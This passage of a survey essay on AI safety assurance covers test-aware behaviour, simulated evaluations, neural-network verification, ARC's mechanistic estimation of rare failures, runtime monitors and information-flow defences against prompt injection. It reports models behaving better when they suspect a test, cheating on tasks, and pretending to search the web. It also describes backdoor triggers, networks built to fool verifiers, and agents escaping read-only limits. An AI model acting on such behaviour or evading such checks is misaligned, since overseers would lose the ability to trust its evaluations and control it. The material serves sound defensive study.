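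Other evidence on that point is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

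### Making tests more like real use

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take users' conversations with an older model, remove the older model's last reply and have the new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled these simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones.

The simulations also forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. Most forecasts for the GPT-5 series were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for 8 of the 11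 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Simulation is harder for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, with access to the right version of the code and records of past responses. A separate model, given pairs of real and simulated conversations, did no better than guessing at which was real. But even a perfect simulation covers only the requests in the sample. They note that a million simulated conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

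Another remedy is to alter the model's internal activity during a test to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used this technique to make it behave as it did with real users. When Anthropic tried the technique on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). The technique requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

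A developer can also check a random sample of real answers after release. If the developer picks the sample after the answers are given, nothing in a request can reveal whether its answer will be checked, so the 3/n bound applies to that period of use. But by then any failures have already affected real users. The bound also doesn't cover later periods in which the system has new opportunities. An agent that would steal from a bank only if it obtained the master password could pass every check until it obtained the password.

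## What can be established from a neural network's weights?

An agent's weights determine what it would do if given a bank's master password, even if it has never misbehaved, so someone who can read them might find out in advance. Some researchers try to prove statements that hold for every input in a region. Others try to estimate from the weights how often a network will do something, without running it on samples.

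### Passing ranges through two neurons

A *neural network verifier* is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It tries either to prove the claim for every input in the region or to find a *counterexample*, an input for which the claim is false. The claim is usually *local robustness*, which means that no small change to one given input, such as a photograph, alters the network's answer.

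Many of these networks consist mainly of *ReLU* neurons. Such a neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows a stop sign, and x is a change in the photograph's brightness, anywhere from −1 to 1. Two neurons and an output compute

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

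and a positive y means "stop sign". One of the two neurons always outputs zero, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and y is always between 0.5 and 1.5. The network is therefore robust to these changes.

Interval analysis, the simplest form of abstract interpretation, cannot prove this. It bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, each between 0 and 1, and doesn't track that they can't both be 1 at once. The resulting range for y, −0.5 to 1.5, is twice as wide as the true one. If ten layers each doubled the width in this way, the final range would be about 1,000 times too wide.

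One remedy is to bound each neuron's output by a straight line instead of a number. When a neuron's total z lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and the result is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which proves that y is at least 0.5.

The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is zero and intervals give the right range for y. They also do if x is zero or less, because h₁ is then zero. But each neuron whose total could have either sign can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce about a quadrillion. The leading tools therefore use lines first and split only where the lines are too loose.

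*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method can avoid this explosion for every network. The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Each yes-or-no unknown in a puzzle becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so a network can detect answers that are neither yes nor no. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) is 1 if at least one of x, y and z is "yes" and 0 otherwise. These parts can be combined into a network that reaches a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

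Some networks can be easy to verify even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues, for example, verified properties of collision-warning networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons.

### What verifiers could attempt in 2026

Those collision networks are still among the test problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The problems came in 30 sets, up from 25 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The time limits for the 2026 problems total about 147 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes each.

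Some of the sets show the range of sizes:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| controls a system, with a Lyapunov function to prove stability | 275 | 6 |
| classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| warns aircraft of collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| recognises malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 |
| generates camera images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
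| classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

The largest of these networks is still more than 1,000 times smaller than a language model with hundreds of billions of weights. Even a much faster verifier would need a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It is easy to write down all the slightly brighter versions of a photograph, but nobody can write down a region that contains every way of asking for a plan to rob a bank, or a formula that identifies the answers that would help. Robustness proofs for 200 photographs also cover only 200 small regions and imply nothing about the next photograph.

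The verifier must also be trusted, unless it produces a proof that a small checker can check. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they discover that a claimed proof is wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This matters more now that AI writes verifiers too. A two-person team built vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months using Anthropic's Claude Code.

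### Exact numbers and computer numbers

A proof can also fail because it is about a slightly different network from the one people run. Many verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits. If M is 16,777,216, the computer rounds 1 + M back to M, so it calculates (1 + M) − M as 0 but 1 + (M − M) as 1. Different chips and software libraries may add the same terms in different orders, so they can get different results from the same weights.

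Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that rounding errors can invalidate robustness proofs. They found inputs that changed a trained network's answer when it ran on a computer, even though the inputs lay in regions that a verifier had certified. The verifier was supposed to be sound and complete, but it ignored rounding.

If a network was trained honestly, such failures might affect only inputs on which two answers nearly tie. An untrusted supplier can cause much worse failures. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier tested.

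Suppose one neuron computes 1 + M − M, where M is so large that the chip running the network rounds 1 + M to M, and the rest of the network misbehaves only when the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a proof that the network never misbehaves is correct. Some verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the exact answer always lies inside them. This doesn't help if the verifier subtracts M from M first and gets 1, while the chip adds 1 to M first and gets 0. The verifier has to cover every order of addition that might occur in use, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder.

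Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of this problem. The earlier rules allowed counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted it. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the input region, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. They concede that in borderline cases the verdict still depends on that software, so it may not hold for another implementation of the same network.

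### Short proofs from understanding

Verifiers usually treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether understanding how a network works lets one prove more about it with less computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

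One study trained small transformers to read a list of K numbers and output the largest. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. But each extra number in the list multiplies the number of lists to check by 64.

The trained network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to most. A proof can use this to check only the lists that are hardest for the network, which contain at most three different numbers, so there are on the order of 64³ cases, or about 262,000. Still shorter proofs replace the network's exact table of attention scores with the general pattern "larger numbers get more attention" and a limit on how far any score departs from it.

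Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy, although a more faithful understanding of the network improved the guarantee for a proof of a given length. The main obstacle was noise, the parts of the weights in which the researchers found no pattern.

Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 leftover terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are effectively random, the terms mostly cancel, and their total is usually between −2 and 2. But a proof that doesn't examine each sign has to allow for any total from −100 to 100. This allowance then grows through the rest of the calculation until the guarantee is useless. Examining every sign would avoid the problem but make the proof long again.

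Later work extended the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects (*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, 2024). Proofs based on their explanation ran about three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so trying them all is easy anyway. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found a compact way to bound the behavior of a layer of ReLU neurons in a network that does clock arithmetic. These results are useful tests of whether an explanation is right, but they are very far from a proof about a language model.

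### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to avoid the problem of noise by estimating instead of proving. ARC would presume that the 10,000 leftover terms are independent and estimate their total as roughly zero, then revise the estimate if somebody found a reason to think the terms reinforce one another. This *mechanistic estimate* comes from the weights instead of from a sample of the network's behaviour.

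ARC judges such estimates by comparing them with sampling. Averaging a network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always match this accuracy with the same amount of computation.

More precisely, let M(c, x) be the network's output, where c is a question about the network and x is the random part of the input. For each type of network there should be an estimator G that receives the weights, an explanation of their structure, the question c and the tolerance ε. The explanation may be at most a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and must satisfy

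E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x. The question c prevents a trivial solution. If G had to estimate only one number, the "explanation" could simply state it. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers to a vast number of possible questions.

G must also be mechanistic, a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Informally, G must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator with only the rough argument would correct its estimate for those 100 inputs and leave it at 0 for the rest. It would revise its estimate for the rest only if it received an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

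This is a strange way to estimate an average, but it makes sense for a network that may behave well only in tests, because good behaviour in 100 tests would not lead the estimator to predict good behaviour elsewhere.

The explanation is meant for the estimator, and ARC expects that it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A human overseer would therefore learn the estimated failure rate but not the reason for it. As with a formal proof of 17 million lines, the overseer would rely on a program to process the details. But a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, whereas ARC's principle doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. ARC relies instead on the procedure that produces the explanation.

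### Estimating very rare outputs

Such an estimator would be useful mainly for finding failures that are too rare for tests to catch. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling ordinary inputs in 2026 would be unlikely to reveal the change in behavior.

Knowing a system's structure can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then one in 10¹⁸, and observing it once by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability with about a million runs and multiply the results.

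*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this kind of estimation on small transformers with one to four layers. One method, a form of importance sampling, searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output. The other, a mechanistic approach closer to ARC's programme, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates it to the rare output. Importance sampling worked better in this first test of the mechanistic approach on language models.

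### The result for wide random networks

ARC did better with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied *multilayer perceptrons*, networks in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random numbers, and the task is to estimate the average output of one particular network when its inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

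The method follows the distribution of activity through the network, one layer at a time. For example, a neuron in the first layer might multiply two inputs by 0.6 and 0.8 and add the results. If the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the total follows another bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After the ReLU sets negative totals to zero, the mean is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network.

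Later layers are harder because the neurons' outputs no longer follow bell curves and are no longer independent. The method describes these outputs by their *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The user chooses a maximum order K. At each layer, the method updates all cumulants up to order K and drops most of the others. After the last layer, it returns the mean.

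This works because random weights in a wide network make the higher cumulants small. With n neurons in each layer, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The paper's main theorem compares the time needed to reach a squared error of order ε²:

- Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε².
- The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε².

The new method is therefore faster by a factor of n, up to a constant factor. The theorem holds as n grows while the number of layers stays fixed. It assumes that the neurons apply polynomials instead of ReLUs, and that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

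Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method started to do worse than sampling at K = 4. However, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

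The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step so that its output showed whether a value exceeded 3, then compared the method with estimates from about 5,700 samples, which needed a similar amount of computation. For events with a probability of around two in a million, the method's typical error was below 30%. Sampling would miss such an event about 99% of the time and estimate its probability as zero.

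These results are estimates rather than proofs. The theorem limits the average error over randomly drawn networks. If the average squared error is ε², then at most 1% of random networks can have an error above 10ε, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones. It also doesn't cover a network that someone has chosen to deceive the estimator. Sampling is less efficient here, but its guarantee is stronger because its statistical bounds hold for any network, as long as the inputs are a fair sample.

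Depth is another unsolved problem. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates of random networks. The first main round used networks with 32 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks in the next round four times as wide and half as deep, partly to make ARC's kind of method more competitive.

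### From random to trained networks

A random network can't do anything useful or dangerous, but ARC compares its result about random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if an estimator could account for each step of training as it happened, it would end up with an explanation of the trained network.

Training makes this difficult because it can make a few high-order cumulants very important, and the current method drops them. The estimator would need advice about which ones to keep. ARC hopes to build up this advice during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC considers even doubling the total compute well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

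Another reason to watch the training is that, if obfuscation of the kind used in the backdoor theorems is possible, the finished weights can have structure that no feasible inspection would reveal. ARC believes that an estimator needs a record of how the structure arose to withstand such obfuscation. If so, an overseer who receives only the finished network could not use such an estimator.

So far there is little evidence that the step to trained networks will work. ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* provides trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging tests of whether a network can be fully explained. ARC acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure in weights and using it to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure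 on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### What should an explanation explain?

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the programme can succeed even in principle. One of his objections concerns facts that a network has simply learned from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often occur together in its training text, and the weights contain no deeper explanation. But if an explanation may treat any regularity as a brute fact, it could treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as one too, and so miss a deceptive model. Always searching for a deeper explanation is also a problem, because a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned about gravity, and the search could use up its budget on rediscovering Newton's theory.

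ARC has given a more definite answer since he wrote, one that separates the network from the world. The estimator may learn facts about the world from samples, such as how often people ask for help with homework, because nothing has optimised those facts to fool an overseer. But training has optimised the network's weights to look good, so the estimator may not assume without checking that the network behaves well. The explanation can leave out unimportant details, and the estimator can use its computing time to check them directly.

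This division is sensible, but it works less well when an attacker writes the inputs, because the attacker is trying to fool the overseer too. ARC has also done little work on real data. It says the problem only recently became a series of definite technical questions, which it has not yet had time to study.

Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* shows how much an estimate of a model's rate of misbehavior can depend on facts about the world. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 sampled requests. If the three properties are independent, they occur together in about 8 requests in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high. The weights may contain no information about which of these cases holds.

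As Matolcsi describes ARC's position, an estimator needs only as much information about such correlations as the model has. He says that in a year at ARC he never worked out exactly what this meant. If a scheming model has formed its own estimate of when an opportunity will arise, the overseer could try to extract that estimate. But extracting a model's knowledge is the problem ARC originally set out to solve.

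### Triggers and catastrophe detectors

ARC also wants to search for distributions of inputs on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, and then train the model to reduce that chance. Its plan therefore doesn't depend entirely on knowing how often each kind of request occurs. Trainers wouldn't need to see the model misbehave, because the estimate could show that it might.

Matolcsi's hardest case for this plan comes from Paul Christiano, who now leads ARC. An AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. People may factor it one day, and the AI could recognise the factors immediately. But any distribution the trainers can write down today gives the right factors a tiny probability, less than one in 10³⁰⁰ if it picks numbers of the right size at random. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small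 to affect training. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that it would need a more sophisticated method for this case, and he knew of no proposal for one.

The estimator also needs a *catastrophe detector*, a program that decides whether an output is catastrophic. ARC suggests that this could be a team of AI models that investigates each output at length. Running the detector on every answer may be too slow, but a mechanistic estimate could in principle predict how often it would flag an output without running it each time. However, a model smarter than the detector might find catastrophic actions that look harmless. The estimate would then be low because it would correctly predict that the detector doesn't flag those actions.

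ARC's proposed remedy is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would raise an alarm when an output looks good for an unusual reason, such as a camera showing a diamond in its vault because someone has tampered with the camera. ARC reports that nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that in 2026 work on it is mostly on hold. ARC's current priority is to explain why trained networks perform well at all. Its leadership puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

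An estimator would be easier to use where the catastrophe has a simple definition. In the bank run by an opaque agent, the detector could be one line of code that checks whether money has left Alice's account without her signature. The agent couldn't disguise that event, so the remaining difficulty would be estimating its probability from the agent's weights and the requests the agent will receive. But the bank could also put the same check inside the `transfer` function to block unsigned transfers, and then it wouldn't need the estimate.

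## Can a property be enforced from outside the system?

The signature check that the bank could put inside its `transfer` function is a *mediator*, a small program between a complex system and whatever the system can affect. The mediator passes on acceptable actions and blocks or replaces the rest. The verifier has to prove that the mediator lets only acceptable actions through and that the system can't bypass it. Neither proof depends on how the system chooses its actions, so a more complex system doesn't make them harder.

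### A slow program that guards a fast one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed building safety-critical systems this way. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a company has a slow sorting program it has verified and a fast one too complicated to verify. It lets the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified module, which can move items but can't add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, the module goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead.

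The result is correct even if the fast program is malicious. For a million items, a simple method like the slow program's could take about 500 billion comparisons, while the check takes fewer than a million. The company also gets a liveness property, meaning that the list eventually gets sorted, because the slow program always finishes. A mediator that could only block actions would not provide this, since blocking an action does not sort the list.

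In physical systems, a monitor often can't tell whether a command is correct. In Sha's *Simplex architecture*, it only has to check whether a simple, verified controller could still recover the system after the command. A more complex controller normally runs the system, and if one of its commands fails the check, the monitor blocks the command and hands control to the simple controller. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older design can handle.

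The verifier also has to show that the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one or the monitor, and that the simple one always gets to run in time.

### When to brake

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but nothing can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to intervene while there is still room to brake.

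Suppose an AI is driving towards a wall at v = 20 metres per second. The brakes slow the car by b = 5 m/s². The monitor checks the car every τ = 0.5 seconds, and between checks the AI can accelerate by at most a = 2 m/s². If the monitor lets the AI carry on until the next check, the car could cover another 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s, and braking from that speed takes 44.1 metres. The monitor should therefore let the AI continue only if the distance to the wall is at least

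D = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) = 54.35 metres.

The monitor brakes immediately if the wall is closer than D. This rule preserves the inductive invariant that, at every check, the brakes can still stop the car in time. If the wall is at least D away, the invariant will hold at the next check whatever the AI does. If the wall is closer, the invariant guarantees that there is enough room to brake. Any delay in the brakes' response has to be added to τ.

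If the calculation left out the AI's use of the accelerator, it would give a distance of 50 metres, and the car could hit the wall at about 6.6 m/s.

The quality of the backup determines how much freedom the complex controller gets. If engineers could prove only that the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the monitor would have to intervene at about 65 metres. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that Simplex is limited in this way generally, because the monitor can use only the states that engineers have certified as recoverable. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks provably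 avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, until an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system's requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and pilots can turn it off. One pilot said a single needless intervention would probably lead pilots to turn it off. It is reasonable to give pilots this option because they have good reason to want the protection, but an AI whose goals are in doubt shouldn't be able to turn off the system that constrains it.

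### Shields and filters

*Shielding* applies the same idea to systems that learn by trial and error. Before training, a program uses a simplified model to work out which actions could make a violation unavoidable. The shield then blocks those actions.

A robot might move up to one metre a minute and use one unit of battery a minute, even when standing still. It must never run out of power away from its charger. The program first marks every state in which the battery is empty and the robot is away from the charger. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, such as being two metres away with one unit left, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the remaining states, the battery has at least one unit for each metre between the robot and the charger. The shield allows any action that keeps the robot in these states.

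According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield doesn't depend on how the learner works. In the paper's experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and shielding usually improved learning. The main drawback is that someone must supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when.

When the surroundings are partly random, a shield can instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests several thresholds on a simulated agent that crosses slippery ground near lava. A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because small risks add up over many steps.

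A *barrier filter* changes an action as little as possible instead of blocking it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives a common form of it. Let h(x) be a function that is positive or zero in the safe states and negative elsewhere, and suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u when the controller takes action u. The filter chooses the u closest to the action the controller asked for, subject to

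∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The left side is the rate of change of h, so setting h = −B and α = −λ gives the looser barrier condition that kept the cold store near its target. A system that starts in a safe state therefore remains in safe states.

Suppose a warehouse trolley must stay at least 2 metres from a wall and can change its speed almost instantly. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, and let h = d − 2. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition limits the trolley's speed towards the wall to 0.5(d − 2). At 12 metres the limit is 5 m/s, so if the AI commands 8 m/s towards the wall, the trolley moves at 5 m/s, but a command of 3 m/s goes through unchanged. At 4 metres the limit is 1 m/s.

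A heavier trolley might be unable to slow down as quickly as the condition requires. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when such conflicts leave the filter with no permitted action. The filter also doesn't guarantee progress. If an obstacle lies directly between a robot and its goal, the smallest safe change may be to stop, and the robot may stay there forever. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points and cases in which the system circles endlessly.

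### Tracking where an agent's data came from

A mediator for an AI agent that handles email can track where information comes from and where it goes. *Information-flow control*, a technique from computer security, does this by attaching labels to data and checking them before each consequential action. Its main use for AI agents is against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

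CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the agent into two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in a chat channel and message him about a meeting. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the channel's text. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

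If someone writes "forward all files to me" in the channel, that text can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. But text in the channel might cause the second model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. A policy that allows messages only to addresses from trusted sources would block both this attack and the original request. *SPA* (2026) notes that guarantees from such policies depend on people writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

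*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic guarantee as *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent follows a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks, while completing a comparable share of tasks.

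The program exists before anything runs, so a verifier can also check the whole plan in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues turn the program into a finite abstraction and check properties such as "every open incident ticket eventually gets closed", which CaMeL's checks on single tool calls can't naturally express. The abstraction allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the verifier may reject some acceptable plans.

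*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Data derived from several sources inherits all their restrictions. If Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Cal another, only Ben may read a summary of both. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Another allows data to go only to people who may read it.

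An agent that read every email directly would soon be unable to take any consequential action. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. A separate model can answer restricted questions about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the plan.

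Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data changes nothing in the places an outsider can see. But the sequence may depend on a secret. If the agent calls one tool when a confidential budget is above a million and another when it is below, anyone who can see the calls learns whether the budget is above a million. The proof also doesn't cover clues such as timing.

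On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against any of the agents with checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them:

| Tasks | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
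| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Better models lose less performance when the policies are enforced. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Telling the agent about the labels and policies also reduces how often it needs human approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a version of FIDES that plans around the policies needed 19.2 human approvals instead of 36.8, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% instead of 75.7%).

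### Three conditions

These methods guarantee a property only if three conditions hold:

- Every channel through which the system could violate the property passes through the mediator.
- The mediator can judge whether an action is acceptable at the moment the system tries to take it.
- Something safe can happen instead when the mediator blocks an action.

How well a system meets them depends on what it does.

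### A power-grid controller

Suppose an AI controls a country's power stations and transmission lines. All its commands can go through one gateway, which makes the first condition fairly easy to meet for direct control. But if the AI also sends demand forecasts to human operators, a false forecast could lead them to shut down a station that the grid will need. The forecasts are therefore another channel, so either the mediator has to check them too or the operators have to get forecasts elsewhere.

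Engineers have equations for how power flows, so the mediator can calculate whether a command would overload a line. It also has to account for later effects, because an AI could drain the grid's storage over a day through individually harmless commands, leaving too little for the evening. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in vehicles, where monitors mostly check for local dangers such as collisions and not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. The grid's mediator can address this by counting stored energy as part of the state from which the backup must recover.

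The third condition is the most expensive, because switching everything off would cause the blackout that the mediator is supposed to prevent. The grid therefore needs spare capacity and a conventional controller always ready to take over. If the largest power station supplies 1,000 megawatts, for example, the mediator should reject any command that would leave less than 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve. This reserve plays the same role as the 54 metres in front of the car.

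### A coding agent

Coding agents usually work through a *shell*, which runs typed commands. Nobody can reliably predict a command's effects from its text, so *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) monitors the effects instead. It runs each command in an isolated environment and records which files and websites the command reads. It keeps changes to files in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the labels permit. Otherwise, it can discard them, which is an almost ideal fallback.

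Nobody can take back a network request, so Flowsh checks each one before sending it. Even a request to read a page can carry a secret in its address. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only web access still managed to post on a public wiki and exchange messages with other agents.

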